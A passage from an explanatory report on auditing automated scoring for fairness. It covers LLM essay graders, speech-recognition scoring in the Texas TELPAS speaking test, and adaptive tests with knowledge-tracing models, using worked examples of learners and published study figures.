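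ETS researchers Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) tried something similar with essays in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o sample essays by students of one ethnic group at a time, and asked the models to infer the group and write more essays like the samples. Both models guessed badly, and whatever the essays contained, GPT-4 favoured "Asian" and GPT-4o favoured "White". The researchers then added the synthetic essays for every group except white students to a training set of 10,875 real essays.

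They report that adding synthetic essays reduced bias, because the standardised mean difference (SMD) fell in every group. The original scorer had given everyone scores that were too high, by 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations. With the synthetic essays, the overall difference fell to between −0.01 and 0.06. It fell just as much for white students, although no essays had been added for them.

Adding the synthetic essays did not shrink the gap between the most and least favoured groups, which was 0.03 before and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards, depending on which synthetic essays the researchers used. The extra essays therefore seem to have corrected a general leniency. Subtracting 0.15 from every score would have done that without them and kept the gap at 0.03.

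Scoring content and language separately addresses style more directly. Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations*, used software that checks essays for scientific ideas, such as the relation between potential and kinetic energy. The software did not penalise non-standard grammar in 307 eighth-graders' essays about roller coasters. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) describes a scorer that receives essays with the parts of the argument and the language errors already labelled. The labels improved accuracy and seemed to reduce some group differences, though others remained.

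With separate scores, the college could see that Linh argues well and needs help with articles, and it could decide openly how much each skill should count. But LLMs are often worse at scoring single traits than overall quality, so the college would need to audit each score separately. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, the best model reached a QWK of 0.60 for overall quality on one set of essays, but only 0.20 for grammar on another.

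Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy and the least predictable. In the same study, replacing a short prompt with the full scoring guide reduced the best model's average error on overall scores from −0.39 to −0.05. But on English learners' essays scored on six separate traits, the full guide made the model harsher, moving the error from −0.66 to −0.83. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to ignore style did not remove the penalties. The instruction may have reduced them, but the researchers did not test the same prompt without it.

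If a scorer is too harsh on everybody, the college can measure the average difference between human and machine scores and correct for it. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* recommends this as the first step, because a handful of human-scored essays was often enough to detect the error, but measuring it precisely takes more. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.63 points, an average estimated from five essays has a margin of error of about 0.55 points, and the college would need about 150 essays to reduce that to 0.10.

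A single offset does not help if the scorer bunches its marks toward the middle. Suppose it gives 2.5 to essays that deserve 2 and 3.5 to essays that deserve 4. Its average error could be zero, which would leave nothing to subtract. Doubling each score and subtracting 3 would correct both marks. This formula is the same for every writer, but it also doubles the scorer's random errors.

### Adjusting scores by group

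Applying the same offset to everyone's scores leaves the adults 0.2 points behind. The college could add 0.2 to adults' scores alone. There is a reasonable argument that this would correct a measurement error and would not give adults an unfair advantage. Without the correction, the college would turn away adults whom its own raters would have passed.

But the 0.2 is only an average. Suppose half of the adults write informally and lose 0.4 points each, while the other half write formally and lose nothing. Adding 0.2 to every adult's score leaves the informal writers 0.2 too low and puts the formal writers 0.2 too high. An 18-year-old who writes informally still loses 0.4 and gets no correction. And if an 18-year-old and an older applicant submitted identical essays that the machine scored 3.85, only the older applicant would reach a pass mark of 4.

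The correction also cannot be more accurate than the human scores it is based on, and the college must know each applicant's group when it scores the essay. Some applicants will not disclose their group, others belong to several, and the law may forbid using this information in scoring. In the speaking test described earlier, building a separate scorer for each first language removed the average differences between groups but made the scores less fair to people of equal ability.

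Kwako and Ormerod suggest removing the part of the model's internal features that predicts group membership, which would require no group data at scoring time. They did not test this and warn that it could reduce accuracy. For now, the college would do better to have people score every essay within about 0.3 points of the pass mark, whoever wrote it. That would protect most of the adults the machine would wrongly fail, as well as the 18-year-old who writes informally.

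### Auditing again after every change

Each of these remedies corrects the errors of a particular model on a particular test. If the college adds 0.4 points because its model is too harsh, and the supplier then releases an accurate version, every score will be 0.4 points too high. A new version can also change which groups lose marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay scoring, therefore examines instability between versions alongside harshness and reliability.

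*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) gives evidence from two computer-science exams. Strong commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human grades as closely as human graders matched each other. An open model did so only after light training on grades from the same exam, and before that training an instructor's edits could disrupt its grading. Doing best on one exam did not predict doing best on the other, and giving the model a persona shifted grades in different directions. The study's advice is to check a grader on the exam it will grade, with the instructor's own prompts.

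The college can make these checks easier to repeat by keeping a fixed test set of several hundred human-scored essays, including extra essays from small groups and its 50 pairs of rewritten essays. It should never use these for training or as examples in a prompt. Whenever the model, prompt or scoring guide changes, staff can rescore the whole set in about an hour and compare the results by group before the new version scores any applicant. It also helps to choose a supplier that lets customers stay on a fixed version, because otherwise the model may change without the college knowing.

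## Auditing automated scores of speech

The college could let Linh explain her algebra aloud instead of typing it. Her score would then depend on a speech recogniser, the software that turns a recording into text. If the transcript is wrong, even a fair scorer will give her the wrong mark.

### From recording to score

Suppose the college asks applicants to compare the two gyms from the earlier problem, which charge $30 and $35 a month. Linh says, "Gym B costs five dollars more each month." The recogniser produces a list of words with each word's start and end times. Other software then measures fluency (words per minute, pauses, the number of "ums"), pronunciation (how closely each sound matches the usual one) and content (whether the transcript contains the ideas a good answer needs). A final model, trained on human scores, combines these measures into a score. Some newer systems score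 the audio directly, which makes it harder to trace an error to its source.

Vietnamese speakers of English often weaken the consonant at the end of a word, so Linh's "five" may sound like "fie". The recogniser picks a word that has the same vowel and is likely to come before "dollars", and the transcript reads "Gym B costs nine dollars more each month." Linh gave the correct price difference but loses the content mark for it.

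The lost mark is construct-irrelevant on an algebra test, but a language test may be meant to measure pronunciation. *TELPAS Online Speaking Assessment Rubrics*, from the Texas school district Bryan ISD, covers the Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS), the state's yearly test for English learners. It lists five scoring criteria: completeness, grammar, vocabulary, use of the first language, and pronunciation and fluency. A rater could fairly lower Linh's pronunciation score for an unclear "five", but Linh should not also lose vocabulary credit because the transcript has the wrong word.

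### Word error rate and what it leaves out

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is word error rate (WER). A person types out exactly what the speaker said, and the auditor counts the differences:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / (words spoken)

Linh spoke eight words and the transcript has one wrong, so the WER is 12.5 per cent. If the recogniser had got "five" right and written "cost" for "costs" instead, the WER would be the same, but she would have kept the mark. An auditor should therefore also count errors on the words that earn marks. *Beyond WER* (2026) notes that few studies of accented speech report how many names and other key terms recognisers get right.

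Recognisers also tend to leave out hesitations. *Beyond WER* cites research in which Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, correctly transcribed only 56 per cent of disfluent words. Second-language learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers. Suppose Linh says 12 fillers per 100 words and Denise says 5. If the recogniser keeps 56 per cent of them, Linh's transcript contains about 7 and Denise's about 3, so the gap shrinks from 7 to 4. The same recogniser could make Linh's content look worse and her fluency look better. These errors might cancel out in her total score, so the auditor should check each measure separately.

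A recogniser that handles many languages may first have to identify which one is being spoken. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) found that when software misidentifies non-native English, it tends to label it as the speaker's first language or a related one. A test that automatically gives zero to answers in another language could therefore give Linh zero for an answer in English. The researchers corrected this bias without using recordings of non-native speakers, by removing the part of the model's internal features that separates native English from the other language. An auditor can check for the problem by counting blank transcripts and automatic zeros for each first language, then listening to a sample of the recordings behind them.

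### Gaps by accent, age and disability

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared speech recognisers on Fair-Speech, a collection of short voice commands. Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 8.2 per cent for native English speakers and 3.8 per cent for native Mandarin speakers. With Qwen3-1.7B, a newer recogniser built around an LLM, the rate for native English speakers was 5.1 per cent, and the ratio between the groups' rates fell from 2.2 to 1.1.

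The native English speakers in the collection are disproportionately Black and Native American, and the study attributes their higher error rate to this. The figures therefore do not mean that a Mandarin accent is easier to transcribe. For example, if 60 per cent of a group speak a dialect with a WER of 11 per cent and the rest speak one with a WER of 4 per cent, the group's average is 8.2 per cent. An auditor who compared only native and non-native speakers would find no penalty for foreign accents and would miss the large penalty for dialect.

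A larger model can also be less accurate for speakers with a particular accent. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, Whisper-large-v3 added 9.6 words for every 100 spoken by people with Indian accents, compared with 1.5 for the smaller Whisper-medium. The newest generation of recognisers added at most about 3. Changing the recogniser therefore calls for a new audit, just as changing the essay scorer does. Both collections lack the pauses and false starts of someone thinking through a test answer, so error rates on a real test could be higher.

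Evidence on the scores themselves is harder to get because it requires human ratings for every group. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) tested a scorer built from fluency measures. Its correlation with human fluency ratings ranged from 0.40 for speakers from Taiwan to 0.94 for speakers from Thailand. But each group had 4 to 20 people, and the uncertainty range for Taiwan was −0.16 to 0.85, so the researchers rightly drew no conclusion about fairness. If the true correlation is 0.8, a sample of 20 speakers typically gives an uncertainty range of about 0.55 to 0.92, and a sample of 200 narrows it to about 0.74 to 0.85. The ETS speaking study described in the first section, with 4,452 people, is much stronger evidence that scoring errors differ by first language.

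The same scorer's results correlated at 0.71 with human ratings of how easy speakers were to understand, but there was almost no correlation (−0.07) among speakers with the same overall rating. The scorer ranked people well on this quality only because fluent speakers also tend to be easy to understand. Someone who speaks slowly but clearly could therefore get too low a score.

That could affect older adults, who often speak more slowly. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) cites a systematic review of how healthy voices change after 50. Because of these changes, a recogniser trained mostly on younger voices may also make more errors on older ones. Children have higher voices and less settled pronunciation.

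Texas publishes one comparison by age, and it covers only schoolchildren. *Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS)*, a chapter of the Texas Education Agency's technical digest, reports that human raters scored random samples of about 5,000 students in each of four grade bands for the 2021 test. Human and machine totals correlated at 0.83 in grades 2–3 and 0.89 in grades 9–12. Young children's scores vary less, which lowers a correlation as it lowers QWK, so the gap doesn't show that the engine is less accurate for them. If errors had been the same size at every age, the correlation in grades 2–3 would have been about 0.80, by a rough calculation from the published spread of speaking levels.

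None of these studies reports a scoring gap for people with speech disabilities. A stutter adds pauses and repeated sounds, which lower fluency measures, and slurred speech is harder for software to recognize. A college will rarely have enough applicants with any one condition to measure the effect, so it should offer these applicants a human scorer from the start. Texas has a similar policy, which lets a person rate the speaking of eligible students who cannot use the online test or who need an accommodation it does not provide.

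### The fall in Texas speaking scores

Until 2017, teachers in Texas rated the spoken English of students learning the language from one-on-one conversations or from what they observed in class. Since 2018, students in grades 2 to 12 have spoken into a microphone, and software has scored most of their answers. The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English*, published in 2024, found that about half of students in grades 4 to 12 reached the top speaking level in the four years before the change, and about 10 per cent in each year since. Students who miss the top level may have to stay in English-support classes, which can keep them out of electives and advanced courses.

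Bilingual educators distrust the scoring software. Edith Treviño, a former state specialist who now coaches students for the test, worries that it penalises fluent children who have an accent, mix in words from their first language or use everyday English.

The setting and the task changed in the same year as the scorer. Students now talk to a computer instead of a teacher they know. To reach the top level, they must speak for 45 to 90 seconds in academic language, with two attempts at each recording. Treviño says the prompts are often too simple to need such long answers. Bryan ISD suggests that students write out their answers before recording them, which is a different skill from holding a conversation.

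The pass marks were also new. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS) Grades 2–12 Standard-Setting Technical Report* (2018) describes how committees of educators set the top speaking level at 28 to 30 points out of 36, depending on the grade. A second committee checked the pass marks for reading, but not for speaking, against further evidence, including a bridge study, which links an old test to a new one.

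The old ratings may also have been too high. The Texas Education Agency's *TELPAS Proficiency-Level Trends* shows that the share of fourth-graders whom teachers placed at the top speaking level rose from 12 per cent in 2005 to 50 per cent in 2017. Students may have improved, or teachers may have become more lenient. The agency last audited teachers' speaking ratings in 2011.

Listening scores are a useful comparison because the listening test also moved from teachers' ratings to a computer in 2018 but does not use a speech scorer. (The agency's records show that teachers rated listening before 2018, although the Tribune describes the test as multiple choice throughout.) The table gives the percentage of students at the top level.

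| Grade | Listening, 2017 | Listening, 2018 | Speaking, 2017 | Speaking, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (teachers rated both years) | 21 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 28 | 7 |
| 3 | 51 | 47 | 41 | 11 |
| 4 | 61 | 17 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 68 | 28 | 58 | 13 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 57 | 5 |
| 7 | 62 | 35 | 56 | 4 |

In grade 4, listening fell by 44 points and speaking by 40, so a new test with new pass marks can cause a drop this large without any speech scorer. But in grades 3, 6 and 7, speaking fell much further than listening. The scorer could explain the extra drop, but so could the recorded task or a stricter pass mark for speaking. The agency warns that results from before and after 2018 are not directly comparable.

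The gap was still there in 2024. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System Summary Report* (2024), 18 per cent of first-graders, whom teachers still rate, reached the top level in listening and 16 per cent in speaking. Among second-graders, who take the online test, 27 per cent reached the top level in listening and 4 per cent in speaking. Something about the speaking test holds scores down, but these figures do not show what.

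### Rescoring and the state's defence

Schools can ask for a human to rescore a speaking test. The Tribune reports that 13 per cent of the speaking tests reviewed in 2022 and 9 per cent of those reviewed in 2023 got a higher score. The Spring Branch district submitted more than 800 tests in 2022, and more than a third got a higher score. The next year, about half of its submissions did.

These rates do not apply to all students. Schools requested a review for less than 1 per cent of tests, and they pay $50 if the score does not rise, so they have good reason to request one only when they expect a higher score.

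The software had originally scored more than 95 per cent of the tests whose scores rose on review. Humans scored about 20 per cent of speaking and writing tests in those years. If the reviewed tests had the same mix, reviewers in 2023 raised about 11 per cent of the software's scores and 2 per cent of the human ones. That would suggest the software is harsher than human raters on the tests that schools challenge.

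A state spokesperson told the Tribune that results often shift when a state starts standardised evaluation of students, and that speaking and writing are naturally harder than listening and reading. The listening results support the first point, but the difficulty of speaking does not explain a sudden fall, since speaking was presumably just as hard in 2017. The state also says that a technical advisory council approved the engine, that people train and monitor it, and that it passes unfamiliar answers to human scorers. Humans checked at least 25 per cent of speaking and writing tests in 2024, compared with between 17 and 23 per cent in the previous six years.

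The agency's published correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 are reasonably high, but they cannot show whether the engine is too harsh. If it took three points off every student's score, the correlation would stay the same, but every student with 29, 30 or 31 points from human raters would miss a pass mark of 29. The digest does not report the average difference between human and machine scores, or any results by accent or first language.

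Small errors can matter more now. The Texas Education Agency's *Raw Score Conversion Table Grades 9–12 Speaking Spring 2026* (2026) sets the cutoff for the top level at 33 points out of 36, compared with 28 in 2018. The state adjusts the cutoff for the difficulty of each year's questions, so the standard has not necessarily risen. But a student can now lose only three points before missing the top level, and a few speech recognition errors could be enough to exceed that margin.

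Teachers used to have trouble judging which scores to challenge because they could not easily hear the recordings. *State Test Reporting Updates 2024-2025*, from ESC Region 13, a regional support centre for Texas schools, says teachers and parents got access to students' spoken answers from the 2025 test. Texas did not release the 2024 test and had no plan to release the 2026 one, so families have this access only in some years.

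### An audit that would separate the causes

To find out what caused the fall, an auditor has to change one thing at a time. Suppose 1,000 students each have a recorded conversation with their teacher and also take the microphone test. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Speech | Who scores it | How the level is set | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The student's teacher | Written descriptions of each level | 50% |
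| Conversation | Trained raters | Written descriptions | 42% |
| Microphone test | Trained raters | Written descriptions | 25% |
| Microphone test | Trained raters | Points and a pass mark | 16% |
| Microphone test | Software | Points and a pass mark | 10% |

In this example, teachers' generosity accounts for 8 of the 40 points, the setting and task for 17, the pass mark for 9 and the software for 6. Teachers could separate the effects of the setting and the task by asking a random half of the students the microphone test's questions face to face.

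Texas could fill in the last two rows without retesting anyone. It had both human and machine scores for about 20,000 students in 2021, and could publish the share who reached the top level under each type of scoring.

The auditor then compares human and machine scores for each accent and age group, both by their average difference and, as with essays, by comparing the machine scores of speakers who received the same human score. First language is a crude guide to accent, so listeners other than the raters should judge how strong each speaker's accent is and, separately, how easy the speaker is to understand. Some raters should know the accents well, or the human scores may contain the same bias as the machine's.

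Raters should work from the audio alone. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lower people's ratings of both the speaker and the content. A rater who reads a faulty transcript while listening may therefore repeat the machine's mistake.

Poor recordings can cause score gaps that look like accent bias. If most Vietnamese speakers attend schools with cheap headsets and crowded test rooms, their scores may suffer as a result. The auditor should measure the volume, distortion and background noise of every recording and repeat the comparison on clean ones. If the machine scores Vietnamese speakers 0.4 points below human raters overall but only 0.1 points below them on clean recordings, most of the gap probably comes from the equipment or the room. Better headsets and a chance to re-record would help, but the affected students need a human score in the meantime.

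The developer can measure how much of the remaining gap comes from speech recognition by having a person type exact transcripts of 200 recordings and running the rest of the scorer on them. If a group's average rises from 2.8 to 3.2 and human raters give it 3.3, recognition errors cause 0.4 of the 0.5-point gap. A better recogniser would then help more than retraining the scoring model.

Texas will soon have a good opportunity to do this. The Texas Education Agency's *TELPAS Resources* says that a new test will replace the current one in 2028–2029, after two transition years. If a sample of students takes both tests, and trained raters score both sets of recordings, the state will be able to explain any change in the results.

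## Checking adaptive tests for learners who start from different knowledge

Essay and speech audits check whether software scored an answer correctly. Adaptive software also selects each learner's questions and controls when the learner stops, so an early error affects all the evidence that follows. The college might use such software for its placement test, which estimates overall ability in algebra, and for a revision course, which tracks each skill separately.

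### How an adaptive test picks the next question

*An Overview of Duolingo English Test Administration and Scoring* (Nydick and Lockwood, 2024) describes a typical procedure. The software first assumes that a new test taker has average ability, so the first question is usually of medium difficulty. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the test taker's ability, finds a set of questions suited to that estimate, and picks one at random so that the best questions don't appear too often.

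The software updates the estimate by averaging the possible abilities, weighting each by how common it is and how well it explains the answers so far. In a simplified example, a quarter of learners have an ability of −2, half have 0 and a quarter have 2. Denise misses a first question of difficulty 0. Under the Rasch model described earlier, learners at the three levels would miss it 88, 50 and 12 per cent of the time. Multiplying these figures by the size of each group, then scaling the results to total 100 per cent, gives her a 44, 50 and 6 per cent chance of being at each level, so her estimate falls from 0 to −0.76. If she then correctly answers a question of difficulty −0.76, her estimate rises only to −0.17, because the second question was easier than the first.

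That is reasonable if the mistake reflects her ability, but not if she only needed a question or two to remember how equations work. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) found that early mistakes can leave able students with considerably low scores for their ability, even on a 45-question test. Lucky guesses by weak students cause much less error.

One reason is that many scoring models allow for lucky guesses but not for careless mistakes. Under the Rasch model, a learner whose ability is four units above a question's difficulty misses it 1.8 per cent of the time, while one whose ability equals the difficulty misses it half the time. A wrong answer is therefore 28 times as likely from the weaker learner. If the model includes a 5 per cent chance that any learner slips on a question they would otherwise get right, the ratio falls to about 8. Rulison and Loken found that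 allowing for slips and relying less on the assumption of average ability together reduced the error for able students who started badly.

The question bank can also put some learners at a disadvantage. In a Korean medical exam described in *Feasibility of applying computerized adaptive testing* (2025), students at both ends of the ability range reached the 50-question maximum because the bank had too few questions at their level. Fink, König and Frey (2025) add in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* that adaptive tests treat estimates of question difficulty as exact, and that large errors in these estimates do the most harm at extreme ability levels. If the college builds its bank around typical school leavers, the test will be less accurate for people who have forgotten most of their algebra.

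Adaptive tests also assume that no item has DIF, and an item that breaks this assumption changes which questions a learner sees next.

Most adaptive tests aim for questions that the learner has a 50 per cent chance of getting right, which is efficient but can be demoralising. In a survey reported in *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives*, about 60 per cent of test takers felt discouraged or unsatisfied. The college could aim for 75 per cent instead. Under the Rasch model, the information from a question is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19. The test would need 40 questions to be as precise as it was with 30. The ten extra questions seem worthwhile if the easier test stops returning adults from giving up halfway.

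### How knowledge tracing decides that a learner has mastered a skill

Knowledge tracing estimates from a sequence of answers whether a learner has mastered a skill. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, describe the standard version, Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a learner either has a skill or does not, and it uses four probabilities for each skill:

- L₀, the chance that the learner has the skill at the start
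- T, the chance of learning it at each practice question
- S, the chance of a slip, a wrong answer from someone who has the skill
- G, the chance of a correct guess by someone who does not

L is the current estimate that the learner has the skill. Bayes' rule turns it into a revised estimate, K, after each answer:

After a right answer: K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: K = L × S / [L × S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

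The software then allows for the chance that the learner picked up the skill from the question itself:

New L = K + (1 − K) × T

When L passes a threshold, usually 0.95, the software declares mastery and moves the learner on.

Suppose the revision course uses typical settings of L₀ = 0.5, T = 0.2, S = 0.1 and G = 0.2. After one right answer, K is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, and L rises to 0.85. After a second, L is 0.97, and the software declares mastery. But for a learner who has never studied the topic properly, the true starting value might be 0.1 and the learning rate 0.05. With those values, the software would need four right answers before declaring mastery.

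| Right answers in a row | L with typical settings | L with the learner's true values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.97 (mastery) | 0.74 |
| 3 | – | 0.93 |
| 4 | – | 0.98 (mastery) |

About one in four such learners who get their first two questions right lacks the skill, although the software estimates the chance at 3 per cent. Most such learners will get at least one of the first two questions wrong and continue to practise, which gives them more chances to learn and to guess. The next table shows how many would eventually pass without the skill under different settings, with slip and guess rates unchanged.

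| Start used by the software | Learning rate used | Right answers needed at the start | Learners passed without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 | 2% |

Correcting only the starting estimate hardly helps these learners, while correcting the learning rate helps much more. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate never falls below 0.2, even after a long run of wrong answers, so three lucky guesses in a row are always enough to pass.

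A learner who moves on from a skill too early misses practice they still need, and then struggles with topics that depend on it. Someone who has guessed their way past one-step equations will get two-step equations wrong, and the software will treat this as a problem with the new topic.

Returning adults can suffer the opposite error. Denise gets her first two questions wrong, remembers the method, and gets everything right from then on. With typical settings, L falls from 0.5 to 0.24 after her two wrong answers, then rises to 0.67, 0.92 and 0.98. She needs five questions, compared with two for a confident starter. Over 40 skills that adds 120 questions, which is annoying but not disastrous. But a placement test that asked only three questions per skill would stop at 0.67 and record her as lacking the skill.

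The cautious settings that protect the first learner make this worse for Denise, who would then need four right answers after her two mistakes. No single group of settings suits both learners. The standard model also leaves out forgetting, so its estimates cannot separate someone who is rusty from someone who never learned the topic.

### Slow and fast learners

Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners, with a learning rate of 0.05, and fast learners, with a rate of 0.3. They fitted a single model to a mixture of the two and used it to decide when each learner could stop. Of the slow learners, 5.5 per cent passed without having the skill, compared with 0.3 per cent of the fast learners. If the same error rates applied independently to each of ten skills, 43 per cent of slow learners and 3 per cent of fast learners would finish lacking at least one skill.

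Some learning platforms have used a simpler rule, which is to stop after three right answers in a row. This rule did worse, passing 10.3 per cent of slow learners without the skill and 0.9 per cent of fast ones. Adaptive practice was still much fairer than giving everyone the same number of questions. To get the gap as low as the single model did, a fixed-length course would have had to give each student about 46 unnecessary questions.

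Fitting separate models to slow and fast learners nearly closed the gap, but only when the simulated learning was all-or-nothing. When the simulated learners improved gradually, slow learners had a 49 per cent chance of answering correctly at the point when they were judged to have mastered the material, compared with 60 per cent for fast learners. Separate models did not narrow this gap. A different model, which assumes gradual improvement and estimates each learner's ability and learning rate as they answer questions, brought both groups to about 96 per cent. When learning was all-or-nothing, that model also passed almost nobody too early, but it gave slow learners an average of 19 unnecessary questions.

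Doroudi and Brunskill count an outcome as equitable if both groups reach the same level of knowledge, however long it takes. That definition suits schoolchildren better than it suits Denise, who may have an hour a week to study. Unnecessary practice could cause her to drop out, so the college should count it as a harm too.

It is also unclear whether real learners differ mainly in how fast they learn. The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* describes the researcher Ken Koedinger's analysis of data from educational software. Above-average students needed fewer than 4 practice attempts to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and below-average students needed more than 13. Both groups gained about the same from each attempt, but the stronger students started with more knowledge. *Critique of Paper*, a blog post, objects that this ignores how much students learn from the initial explanation,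 before practice begins. The objection is a good one, but it matters less for a test, which has to work for students with unequal starting knowledge wherever that knowledge came from.

### Learners who read less well

In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues tested the method on two years of data from 8,549 real pupils who used MATHia, a mathematics program. An existing model estimated each pupil's reading ability from their first few interactions with the program, and the researchers labelled the bottom quarter "emerging readers".

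In 2021–22, knowledge tracing on average rated emerging readers slightly too high and other pupils slightly too low. It predicted that emerging readers would get 70.8 per cent of first attempts right, but they got 68.7 per cent. For other pupils it predicted 75.2 per cent, and they got 77.6. Emerging readers were therefore more likely to move on too early. Stinar and colleagues describe a small bias against emerging readers because the model predicted mastery for them less often, but the average error was in the opposite direction.

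The differences were much larger for some skills. On one skill involving exponents, the model predicted mastery 26 percentage points less often for emerging readers. Some of this difference may be accurate, since a pupil who can't read a problem can't solve it. But the program then assigns more practice with exponents to a pupil who may need help with reading.

Stinar and colleagues suggest tracking reading as a separate skill. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Linh knows the algebra and a 40 per cent chance that she can read a word problem, and she gets it wrong. With the slip and guess rates used above, ordinary knowledge tracing lowers the estimated chance that she knows the algebra from 80 to 33 per cent. A model that treats the problem as needing both skills lowers it only to 72 per cent, because reading is the more likely cause of the error.

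### An audit of four deep models

Many newer systems replace the four probabilities with a neural network that learns patterns from millions of answers. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) audited four such models, DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT, on two public datasets. Eedi contains 118,971 pupils' answers to mathematics questions, 15.9 million in total. OULAD contains about 167,000 assessment results from 19,822 Open University students, many of them adults.

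The usual measure of a model's accuracy is AUC, the chance that it gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The audit used a related measure, ABROCA, the area between two groups' accuracy curves. It is zero if the model separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both groups.

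| Trait | Eedi | OULAD |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Bias in all four models (0.018 to 0.023) | No bias found by area deprivation |
| Gender | None or negligible | Bias in all four (0.015 to 0.019), but one result is uncertain |
| Age | Clear only in AKT, which predicted under-13s better than over-16s | Not significant after correction for many tests |
| Previous education | Not recorded | No bias found |

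The most accurate model on Eedi, AKT, was also the most biased against poorer pupils. Without the part that estimates each question's difficulty, its accuracy (AUC) fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and its bias (ABROCA) from 0.023 to 0.018, both close to the other models' results. Some individual skills showed much larger differences than the average, up to 0.122.

The results also depended on which scores counted as correct. Dang and colleagues counted an OULAD score of 70 or more as correct. The gender bias was no longer significant with a cut-off of 60, but it was larger with the official pass mark of 40, and bias by area deprivation also appeared at that mark.

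They tried two common remedies. One gives under-represented combinations of group and result more weight in training, and the other trains the model to hide which group a student belongs to. Neither changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015, except in one case where hiding the group cut the model's AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. Stinar and colleagues also found that reweighting had almost no effect.

The results for age and previous education offer only limited reassurance about people like Denise. Each OULAD student contributed only seven or eight predictions, and the data do not show how long students had been out of education. ABROCA also measures only how well a model ranks answers. If a model added 10 percentage points to every forecast for poorer pupils, ABROCA would not change, but many more of those pupils would pass the mastery threshold too early.

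An auditor therefore also needs to check calibration, which is whether learners given an 80 per cent chance of success succeed 80 per cent of the time. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) found that calibration showed much clearer differences between models than AUC did. It also warns that testing a model on randomly chosen students from the same period does not show how well it will work for next year's students.

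### Removing the gap from the forecasts

*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) shows why forcing a model to predict equal success for every group can harm the group that is behind. In the Eedi data, poorer pupils' performance was about 8.5 percentage points lower than that of other pupils. But after the researchers removed the group difference from a model of how pupils learn, the model predicted almost no gap.

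In the Eedi test data that Dang and colleagues used, poorer pupils got 52.9 per cent of questions right and other pupils 60.0 per cent. A model that predicted the overall average of 58.5 per cent for both groups would overestimate poorer pupils' scores by 5.6 percentage points and underestimate the others' by 1.5. Software using these predictions would offer poorer pupils less help, set them questions that were too hard and stop their practice too soon.

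Hounzinhin and colleagues also found that an unaltered DKT network predicted only 58 per cent of the real gap on Eedi, so leaving a model alone does not guarantee accurate forecasts. They argue that a tutor should predict each learner's needs accurately and consider fairness when deciding who gets help. They prove, for a single step and one kind of help, that moving a fixed amount of help between groups can't narrow the gap without lowering one group's expected knowledge. Narrowing it without that loss requires extra help for the group that is behind. They tested this only on simulated students.

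### The first few answers

Every model has the least information about a learner at the beginning, when a returning adult is most likely to make mistakes. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how AUC varied with the number of questions a student had attempted on a skill, using data from 4,743 students on the ASSISTments mathematics platform.

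| Model | 1st question | 2nd | 4th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| DKT | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On the first question, Bayesian knowledge tracing did no better than chance. DKT did better, possibly because it can use a student's answers on other skills, though this helps less with a new student. In *Cold Start Problem*, Bhattacharjee and Wayllace (2025) tested models on students whose data was not used in training. On two of the three datasets, DKT's accuracy started between 45 and 60 per cent and reached about 75 per cent by the 20th question.

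The same researchers then trained a model to adapt to a new student after a few answers (*MAML-KT*, Bhattacharjee and Wayllace, 2026). On one ASSISTments dataset, its accuracy on questions 3 to 10 was 4.6 points higher than that of the best competing model in tests on groups of 10 new students, but only 2 points higher on groups of 50. On another dataset, it briefly fell behind a competing model when students met new skills. Early forecasts have improved, but a college should still not base a placement decision on three or four answers.

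### Checks to run before and during use

Developers can do the easiest check without learners. They feed the software scripted answers, such as two wrong followed by ten right, and record how long the score takes to recover. If an able learner cannot reach the pass mark after two early mistakes, the test is too short or its first questions affect the score too much.

Once real answers come in, the auditor should compare forecasts with results for each group and at each stage. The example below is invented, and each row has the same number of answers.

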